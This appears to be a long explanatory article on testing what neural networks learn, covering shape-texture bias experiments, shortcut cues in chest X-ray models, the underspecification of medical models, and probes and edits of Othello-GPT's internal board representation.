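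Twenty people took part, choosing from written category names instead of icons. Nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals:

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
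| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the fine shuffling than from the filter. A network that recognised animals by fur alone should still have recognised them from shuffled squares 37 pixels wide, so the result is good evidence against the simplest version of the texture claim. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training can reduce this reliance.

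Part of the disagreement, though, comes from different definitions of texture. Geirhos and colleagues define it as any region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a crowd of bottles counts. Burgert and colleagues reserve the word for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and treat the contours of a part as local shape. A network that recognised objects from small parts, without relying much on how they fit together, could look texture-biased in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment and reliant on local shape in Burgert and colleagues'. The standard ResNet-50 did not depend much on an object's overall outline in either experiment.

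### What else the shuffling changed

Shuffling also creates something that ordinary photographs don't have, a grid of sharp lines where the squares meet. The lines could confuse a network whatever cues it normally uses. To test this, Burgert and colleagues copied thin strips along the boundaries of the shuffled squares and pasted them onto the unshuffled photographs:

| Network | Grid | Accuracy kept with lines only | Accuracy kept after shuffling |
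|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 4 by 4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8 by 8 | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 4 by 4 | 87% | 84% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 8 by 8 | 55% | 34% |

For the standard network, shuffling did much more damage than the lines alone, which supports the main conclusion. But with the newer training and the 4-by-4 grid, the lines alone caused 13 of the 16 points lost. The lines also interrupt some of the object's edges, as the researchers point out, so even this control can't fully separate the effect of an unfamiliar pattern from the effect of damage to shape.

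The newer networks' better results are ambiguous for a related reason. Their training often included altered pictures, such as ones with patches erased at random. The networks may do better because they rely less on local shape, or only because they were trained on damaged images. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility.

Their choice of photographs matters as well. For most categories they took the 50 photographs that a ResNet-50 had labelled most confidently. Such photographs probably contain plenty of evidence for the right answer, so a network may be able to lose one cue and manage with the others. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a standard ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy after texture suppression and 24% after local shape suppression. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of the categories, but losing texture was considerably more harmful than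 the 80% figure suggests. (Choosing among 1,000 labels is also harder than choosing among 16.)

The results differ outside everyday photography. ResNet-50 networks trained on satellite images lost substantial accuracy when the researchers suppressed texture, and most of those trained on medical images were particularly sensitive to the loss of colour. According to *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How AI “Sees” Images*, an article from BIFOLD, where three of the researchers work, the project began as an attempt to compare networks trained on satellite images with those trained on everyday photographs. Cue-conflict pictures had been available only for everyday photographs.

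### Two repairs with different answers

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to identify both the shape and the texture in the original cue-conflict pictures. Participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. Someone who can't recognise a texture as clocks will choose the shape, whichever cue they normally prefer. The human score of 95.9% may therefore be partly due to textures that people couldn't recognise.

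Kim and colleagues also criticise the formula. A network that matches the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%, though the first recognises far less. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues tested matched the shape in 11.7% of pictures and the texture in 48.4%. Shape bias leaves out its other answers, about 40% of the total.

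Another problem is that the cue-conflict test considers only a small set of categories, although the networks choose among 1,000. A network whose first choice is "rabbit" and second choice is "cat" counts as answering "cat" if "rabbit" isn't on the list. For a group of ImageNet networks, this restriction raised the average share of shape matches from 4% to 20% and the average share of texture matches from 21% to 30%.

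Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents the cues separately. The shape pictures show white contours on a black background, for ten categories with distinctive forms, such as hourglasses. The texture pictures show rearranged patches from inside the object, for ten categories with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. The network ranks the full list of labels, and each picture scores 1 point if the correct label comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. The average score for a cue's pictures is the network's *sensitivity* to that cue.

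A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so it had almost no preference. On the cue-conflict pictures, however, the same network chose texture in 78% of the answers that counted. One network with strong adversarial training appeared to prefer shape, with a shape bias of 74% on those pictures, compared with 22% for the standard network. But it was worse at recognising shapes, scoring only 0.43 for shape against the standard network's 0.56.

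The repair tests shape and texture on different objects, so the balance between the two scores depends partly on whether objects such as hourglasses are easier to recognize than objects such as strawberries. Its white contours on black also resemble the line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues considered too unlike photographs. Kim and colleagues reply that networks label their pictures much more accurately than the cue-conflict pictures, averaging 46% for shape and 63% for texture.

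The researchers judged the new test partly by whether training methods that should encourage the use of shape increased the measured preference for it. The methods did increase it, but not significantly when the researchers used categories without a distinctive shape or texture. The near-tie between shape and texture therefore applies to twenty carefully chosen categories and may not hold for the rest of ImageNet.

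Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, corrected the suppression test and reached the opposite conclusion from Burgert and colleagues. They argue that a large loss of accuracy can mean either that a network relies heavily on a cue or that the alteration destroyed a lot of useful information. The earlier shape score can't distinguish the two because it compares pixels in fixed positions. Moving a picture of a cat five pixels sideways lowers the score sharply, although the cat is just as recognisable.

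They wanted to compare alterations that do equal damage to the differences between categories. They described each picture by a list of numbers from fixed formulas, without using a neural network, and calculated J, the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is:

SDI = 1 − J(altered pictures) ÷ J(original pictures)

For example, if J falls from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75. The researchers blurred pictures to suppress texture and bent them along a grid to disrupt shape. Bending avoids the sharp lines that shuffling creates. At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending, so by this measure the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

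Matching the strength of the alterations makes this comparison fairer, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations themselves, and either change could have contributed to the reversal. Their blur weakened the edges of objects, so some of the loss they attribute to texture may come from shape. The index also covers only information that their formulas capture. If blur removes details that the networks use but the formulas miss, two alterations with the same index won't be equally damaging to the networks.

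The evidence supports the claim that networks given ordinary ImageNet training usually follow texture in cue-conflict pictures made by style transfer, and that other training can change this. It remains unclear whether the networks rely more on texture than on shape in normal photographs, and the answer may depend on where one draws the line between a texture and a small shape. Some researchers still treat the broader original claim as established. Girija (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, attributes a "strong inductive texture bias" to convolutional networks. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports, based on cue-conflict pictures, that standard vision networks mostly prioritise texture.

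### What an image test should report

A conflict test can be much more informative than the original shape-texture test. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) built seven conflicts for vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. One conflict put the name of one object across a picture of another. Every category appeared equally often in each role, so a tendency to answer "dog" couldn't be mistaken for a tendency to follow pictures over words. The researchers also checked that the models recognised at least one of the cues, and the models usually did so in well over 90% of cases. They also measured how evenly each model divided its probability between the cues, whereas the shape-bias formula counts a near-tie the same as a confident choice.

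For some conflicts, the wording of the question made a large difference. Google's Gemma-4-12B chose the written word 6.6% of the time when asked which option best described the image, and 98.7% of the time when directed to the text. Directing it to the foreground or background object had much less effect, raising its choices of those objects to 76% and 68% respectively. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) had found that prompts could also shift preferences between shape and texture, but without fundamentally changing which cue the models relied on. Measuring a model's preference with one question therefore isn't enough to determine which cues it can use.

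Researchers who test a network on altered images should report how often people recognise the images and give every category of answer, including those that match neither cue. They should test several strengths of each alteration and measure what each one removed and what else it changed. They should also explain how they chose the images and decided what counted as correct. For example, Burgert and colleagues accepted a label only if the network gave it a probability above 50%. When they accepted the most probable label instead, the standard ResNet-50's score under local shape suppression rose from 28% to 36%. The order of the results didn't change, which readers could check only because the researchers published both sets of scores.

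A report should also interpret successes and failures differently. If a network still recognises cats after an alteration has really removed their texture, it didn't need texture for those pictures. If it fails, it may have needed the texture, or the picture may have been too strange for it to process normally. A control that looks equally strange but keeps the original cue, like the pasted grid lines, helps distinguish these explanations. It also helps to know which alterations the network saw in training, since a network trained on blurred photographs may pass a blur test for that reason alone.

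## Chest X-rays: testing on data from other hospitals

Testing a network on X-rays from another hospital changes many cues at once, including some that nobody has thought of, because each hospital has its own scanners, patients and record-keeping. Unlike when they alter photographs, researchers don't have to guess which cues the network might be using. Medical researchers call this *external validation*. It is out-of-distribution evaluation with differences that nobody designed, unlike the reversed shading of the striped images. But if accuracy falls, any of the differences could be the cause.

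### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a standard convolutional network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 X-rays came from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai in New York (34.2% of 42,396 images) than at the National Institutes of Health, or NIH (1.2% of 112,120), or in an Indiana network (1.0% of 3,807). They used the Indiana images only to test the pneumonia networks.

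They measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | NIH alone | Mount Sinai alone | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

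The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana. This drop may not be a failure to generalise, because the network scored below 0.815 on each training hospital's images alone. The question is why it did so much better when the two hospitals' images were mixed together.

### How a hospital can stand in for a disease

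Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 500 X-rays, of which 180 show pneumonia at A and 20 at B. A network ignores the lungs and scores every image from A above every image from B. Of the 200 images with pneumonia, 90% come from A. Of the 800 without it, 40% do. Now pick one image with pneumonia and one without:

- In 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of cases, the pneumonia image is from A and the other is from B, so the network ranks them correctly.
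- In 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of cases it is the other way round, and the network is wrong.
- In the remaining 42%, both images come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half.

The AUC is 0.54 + 0.42/2 = 0.75, although the network cannot recognize pneumonia and would score 0.5 at either hospital alone. If it could also recognize pneumonia well enough to score 0.75 within each hospital, its AUC on the mixture would rise to 0.54 + 0.42 × 0.75 = 0.855.

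In the real data, sorting the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. If we also rank every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and order the images within each hospital only as well as the network did, the AUC is about 0.93. The network scored the same on the mixture, so that score is no evidence that it read lungs any better than it did within each hospital, where its AUCs were 0.733 and 0.805.

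Another network that Zech and colleagues trained to name the hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. This establishes that the cue was available, not that the pneumonia network used it. To test that, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and always with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

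| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is the best evidence in the study, because the scanners and labelling methods were the same in all five sets. The more the hospital revealed about the disease, the better the networks did on familiar hospitals, and the gain disappeared in Indiana. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the differences within the last column are uncertain.)

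The problem also occurs within a single hospital. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

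Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than a proxy. A network trained only at NIH could not have learned to use the hospital as a proxy, because all its training images came from the same one, yet its AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The patients differed, since most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labels differed too, because Mount Sinai's labelling software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Even a network that had learned exactly what pneumonia looks like would lose accuracy against these looser labels.

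Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the network. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports on a competition to identify rare findings on chest X-rays. Every entry scored higher on the outside hospital's images than on those from the main source. The outside set had only 79 images and a different mix of conditions, so the organisers don't treat the result as proof that the networks generalise.

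### How researchers found the cues in COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups published networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors to find out what they had learned. The usual training data combined 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites with 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH, so any visible difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. The researchers also trained detectors on a second dataset, in which the positive and negative images all came from the Valencia region of Spain.

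DeGrave and colleagues report AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the dataset used for training, and between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. The gap persisted when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the labels might have explained the gap. Journals tend to print X-rays with visible disease, whereas the Spanish positive cases were identified by laboratory tests, so some of those patients' lungs may have looked normal.

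They then looked for the cues the networks were using. *Saliency maps*, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a network's output, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the markers that show which side of the body is which. Next, the researchers trained networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive and positive ones as negative. The redrawing made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudy lungs are a real sign of the disease, but it often changed the markers and borders too.

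Finally, they edited X-rays by hand. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the detector's probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised it more. For the positive image, the probability fell from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the detector would still have classified it as positive. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120.

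The edits are much stronger evidence than the saliency maps because they changed one thing and had a control. They show that a marker can have a very large effect on an image's score, but not how much of the detectors' overall accuracy came from markers. DeGrave and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of disease. About half of the performance was lost on the other dataset, and they suspect that proxies account for part of the rest.

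Their suspicion is reasonable because some proxies work in both places. In both datasets, patients' positions differed in similar ways between positive and negative images. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in either dataset, which would help a detector wherever more men than women had the disease. A good score at a new hospital therefore rules out only the proxies that fail there. Zech and colleagues describe a proxy that could work at almost any hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. It would then miss untreated patients, who are the ones in need of a diagnosis.

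Better data and training can remove particular proxies. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found differences in sharpness and contrast that could serve as proxies in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), training a network to ignore the direction from which the X-ray was taken improved its results on X-rays from an outside hospital.

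### The same recipe can produce different models

In the mixed pneumonia data, using the hospital as a cue improved the score, so we should expect most networks trained on that data to use it. Often, though, the data underdetermine what a network learns. They favour neither the proxy nor the intended concept, and chance decides which one the network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Training the same network twice can produce two such models, and they may behave very differently on other data.

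The *random seed*, a number that determines such things as a network's starting weights, introduces chance into training. D'Amour and colleagues trained models with different seeds and compared them on *stress tests*, which check whether a model behaves as its intended use requires. Across 50 copies of an ordinary photograph classifier, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on normal images and 2.4 percentage points on heavily pixelated ones.

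They ran three medical experiments:

- **Eyes.** Ten models looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They agreed closely on an ordinary test of 3,712 images. On 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, their AUCs varied more than the smaller sample would easily explain (p = 0.007).
- **Skin.** Ten models classified skin conditions. For one of four skin types, with 798 images, their accuracy varied more than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03). One such result out of four is weak evidence, and the researchers call it exploratory.
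- **Kidneys.** Fifteen models predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using a dataset of 703,782 patients' records. There were five seeds for each of three architectures. All the models scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on an ordinary test, on a scale that combines how many cases a model catches with how many of its alarms are correct. The researchers then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread out. Two models that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions about different patients or at different times.

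The time of a blood test partly reflects hospital routine and how worried the doctors are. Some kidney models relied on this timing more than others. A model trained without it did just as well in ordinary testing, so the data did not require the models to use it.

A stress-test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested. If a retina model passes with the new camera, another model trained with the same code and data may still fail, even if both score the same on ordinary tests. Hospitals need results for the exact weights they will run, and new results each time the developer retrains. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about an architecture or a training method have to test models trained with several random seeds. Developers can also train ten models and keep the one that does best on the stress tests, but they then need fresh data to measure how good it is.

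### Medical models in 2026

Large gaps between hospitals persist. Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, trained a convolutional network with five seeds to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.999 on new images from the same collection and 0.629 on each of two outside collections. The outside images weren't simply too hard. MedSigLIP, a medical model that compares images with written descriptions, scored 0.976 and 0.907 on them without any further training. (These images are public, so MedSigLIP may have seen them before.)

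MedSigLIP had a different weakness in that it struggled to tell tuberculosis from other illnesses. In the collection used to train the other network, its AUC was 0.953 when the patients without tuberculosis were healthy and 0.647 when they had some other illness. In images from two Vietnamese hospitals, its AUC for telling tuberculosis from pneumonia was 0.331, so it usually gave the pneumonia image the higher tuberculosis score. A model that had learned "abnormal lungs" would behave like this. The wording of the text descriptions may have contributed, since one of those for patients without tuberculosis was "a normal chest x-ray without tuberculosis". The two outside collections on which MedSigLIP did well contain only tuberculosis and normal X-rays, so a model could do well on both by detecting abnormal lungs.

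General-purpose models raise another problem because they answer written questions about images, and the text may reveal the answer. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from questions published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 80.9% to 67.6%. Many of the questions describe the patient, so a doctor could also answer some of them without the image. But GPT-5 still got 37.7% right on 175 questions that clinicians judged unanswerable without the image, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Its accuracy fell to 20% once the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones, which suggests the original options contained clues or the model remembered the questions.

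In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six image benchmarks when they received no images, though guessing on multiple-choice questions accounts for part of that. A small text-only model, trained on a chest X-ray benchmark's questions without the images, outscored radiologists on that benchmark. High scores on such benchmarks are therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

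A model that can guess without an image may still use the image when it has one, so swapping the image is a more direct test. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached 83% accuracy with an X-ray and accompanying text, but only 67% and 68% with the X-ray alone, where guessing gives 50%. Replacing the X-ray with one from the opposite class overturned a correct answer in 2% to 15.5% of cases, depending on the model, while misleading text caused far more errors.

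Newer models can do well on a task that can't be solved from the text. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could spot misaligned pairs of brain scans. GPT-6 Astra was right 91.3% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 76.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. When first shown one aligned and one misaligned example, they reached 96.3% and 86.5%. This is good evidence that they use the images, though noticing a misalignment is much simpler than making a diagnosis. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven leading systems on 32 real cases and report that the models stopped reading an image at the first finding. The researchers chose cases with features known to mislead such models, so the study can't show how often this happens in ordinary practice.

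### Approval and updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical AI products. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with its product. The manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). If a change involves retraining, the kidney and retina results are a reason to repeat the stress tests, even when the ordinary test score hasn't changed. A plan that required only the ordinary test could allow a model that relied on different cues.

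FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a non-binding draft, gives the agency's broader recommendations for managing AI products throughout their life. It includes an example of a *model card*, a short summary of a model for its users. An FDA agenda puts the final version on the agency's B-list, behind higher-priority guidance.

### Useful without the concept

A model can help patients without having learned the doctors' concept if the cue it uses is reliable and provides information the doctor lacks. The time of a blood test, for example, may help to predict kidney injury while hospital routines stay the same. Using the hospital as a cue for pneumonia was also statistically valid, since a Mount Sinai patient in that data was more likely to have it. But a useful model has to distinguish between the patients the doctor is unsure about, and this cue can't do that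 for a doctor at Mount Sinai because all her patients are there.

A hospital that accepts a tool on these terms has to keep checking that it works, because the relation between the cue and the disease can change. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier at a single institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on one group of patients and 0.67 on another group whose data came from a mostly later period. The cutoff for raising an alarm may also need to change. Akhtar and colleagues chose cutoffs that caught 95% of tuberculosis cases in one set of images, then applied them to four models on four other sets. The models still caught 95% in only 4 of the 16 combinations.

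Checking a model's accuracy takes a lot of work when a disease is rare. If 1% of X-rays show pneumonia, 5,000 images contain about 50 cases. A model that catches 95% of cases would miss two or three of them, and one that catches only 85% would miss seven or eight. To notice the difference, staff would need confirmed diagnoses for thousands of patients, including those the model had cleared, because the missed cases are among them. A model can also change the data it relies on. If it uses the timing of blood tests as a cue, and its warnings lead doctors to order those tests earlier, the timing will no longer relate to disease as it did in the training data.

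Some warning signs are easier to monitor. A hospital can record when it replaces a scanner, changes how it stores images or starts admitting different kinds of patients, and it can track how often the model flags an X-ray. These records don't measure accuracy, but they help staff decide when to check a new sample of diagnoses.

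## Othello: reading and editing a network's internal board

Checking a network's internal activity against the right answer is easier for a board game than for an X-ray, because a short program can compute the position after any list of moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello to test whether a network trained only on lists of moves keeps track of the board.

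In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, starting with two discs of each colour in the centre. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and all the trapped discs change colour. For example, if Black has discs on D4 and E5 and White has discs on D5 and E4, Black can open with C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so knowing who placed it isn't enough to know its colour now.

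Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network learned to predict the next move from the moves so far. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, and each of the 60 playable squares was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to C5.

### Legal moves in unseen games

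In new games, Othello-GPT's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. For another version, trained on about 112,000 human championship games, the rate was 5.17%.

To test whether the network scored well by memorising games, Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the network still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. It can't have memorised games that were missing from its training data. Its training data probably included some of the same positions, though, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

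This score measures only the network's first choice, so a network that always found one easy legal move would score as well as one that found them all. Over the 3.8 million test games, at about 60 moves each, the 0.01% error rate comes to roughly 20,000 illegal moves. A program that applied the rules would make none, so Othello-GPT doesn't compute exactly the intended function, although it comes very close.

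### Reading the board

To find out whether the network represents the board internally, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time when reading the seventh layer's activations. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe was wrong 26.2% of the time.

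Probes on a random network could reach nearly 74% accuracy because the list of moves shows which squares have discs on them, and random weights preserve some of that information. About 47% of the squares in the data were occupied, so a probe that found all of them and guessed their colours at random would be wrong on about 23.5% of all squares. The probes on the trained network did far better than that, so they must have recovered most of the colours.

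It is less clear how much of the work the probe did. The list of moves completely determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could calculate the board from the list by itself. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing a probe's score with a floor, meaning what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, meaning what the full input could predict. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

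(score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If we take the random network's 73.8% as a rough floor and 100% as the ceiling, the Othello probe closes about 94% of the gap, since (98.3 − 73.8) ÷ (100 − 73.8) ≈ 0.94.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check, the *control task*, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Researchers train the same kind of probe to predict randomly assigned labels. In a study of grammar, for example, they might give every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. If a probe scores 98% on the real labels and 97% on the arbitrary ones, its success mainly shows how much it can memorise. If it instead scores 60% on the arbitrary labels, more of its success on the real ones is due to the network's activations.

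### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the information their probes found by changing the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. They then let the network finish its calculation and checked whether its predicted moves were legal on the edited board.

Suppose Black has opened with C5, so White can reply with C4, C6 or E6. The researchers then edit the activations so that the probe's output for D5 changes from a black disc to a white one. On the edited board, White can no longer play C6 but can play B5, D3 or F5, as well as C4 or E6. A network that uses its internal board should switch to this new set of moves, whereas one that works directly from the list of moves played should not, because that list hasn't changed.

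Editing a single layer had less effect, because the next layer could restore the original disc using information from elsewhere in the network. The researchers got the best results by editing five layers in a row. They tried 1,000 edits that produced positions a real game could reach and 1,000 that produced positions no legal game could reach. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves it included plus the legal ones it left out:

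| Edited position | Average errors if the predictions had not changed | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a real game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Every illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so a case with any error has at least two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94% of the edits to reachable positions worked perfectly, as did at least 97% of the edits to unreachable positions. The unreachable positions are the best evidence, because no training game could have contained them. The most natural explanation is that the network combines the edited disc with the others much as the rules require.

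*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the successive layers to scratch paper. Several layers gradually build the board, and several use it, so researchers may be able to read the board from one layer but need to edit more than one to control it.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded from the failure of their linear probes that the network stores the board in an essentially nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same network and found that the labels were the problem. (Nanda also led the modular addition study.) They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent:

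| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The labels matter so much because a linear probe cannot work out a disc's colour from whether it is mine or yours and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for my discs and −1 for yours, and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m × t is +1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can only calculate a sum such as am + bt + c, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, which add up to c > 0. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which add up to c < 0, so no choice of weights satisfies all four. The 75% in the table is about what a linear probe would score if it found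 every empty square and guessed the colours of the discs.

The new labels fit the rules of the game, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, whatever their colour. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. This finding supports their account without relying on the probes.

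A probe's result therefore depends on which concept the researcher tests for. Someone who had tried only the linear black-and-white probe might have concluded that the network stored almost no information about the colours, when it stored nearly all of that information. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions".

The new labels made editing simpler too. Li and colleagues had adjusted the activations in many small steps, but Nanda and colleagues just added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed a disc.

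However, a successful edit doesn't show which rules a network applies to its internal board. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on more than one variant of the game. Editing the board with a probe fitted to a different variant worked nearly as well as using one fitted to the variant being played, which suggests that the networks represent the board in much the same way across variants.

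### A board built from local rules

Othello-GPT can't update its board after each move, as a person following a game would, because a transformer can't feed its finished board for one move back into the start of its calculation for the next. Nanda and colleagues point out that move-by-move updates would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and the network has eight.

Later research found that the network instead relies on many narrow rules. Beckmann and Queloz mention one that updates particular squares only when a player has just put a disc on A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Such a rule is often right, but other rules have to correct it when it is wrong. Some units detect patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Others, called clock neurons, track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are more often legal at that stage, such as edge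 moves late in the game.

These findings are compatible with the probe and editing results, since the network could be using the narrow rules to compute its internal board. But they affect what it means to say that the network has learned the rules of Othello. A person applies one rule for trapping discs along every row, column and diagonal, while the network seems to approximate it with many narrow rules tied to particular squares. This may also explain the network's occasional illegal moves, if the narrow rules conflict in some rare positions.

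The network may not always need the full board. From about the thirtieth move, it often identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read every square correctly, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in a game, most of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simple shortcut might find them. Yet when Nanda and colleagues edited the network's internal board in these later positions, the average number of errors was 0.11, compared with 1.99 without the edits. The board still influenced the answer, so the network may use a shortcut first and then correct the result using the board. An editing experiment can show that a representation contributes to the output, but it can't rule out that the network has another way to reach the same answer.

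### Seven language models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Othello games. After training on the full set of random games, each model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models predicted two moves at once, error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Models pretrained on ordinary text usually did no better than models trained from scratch, and often did worse.

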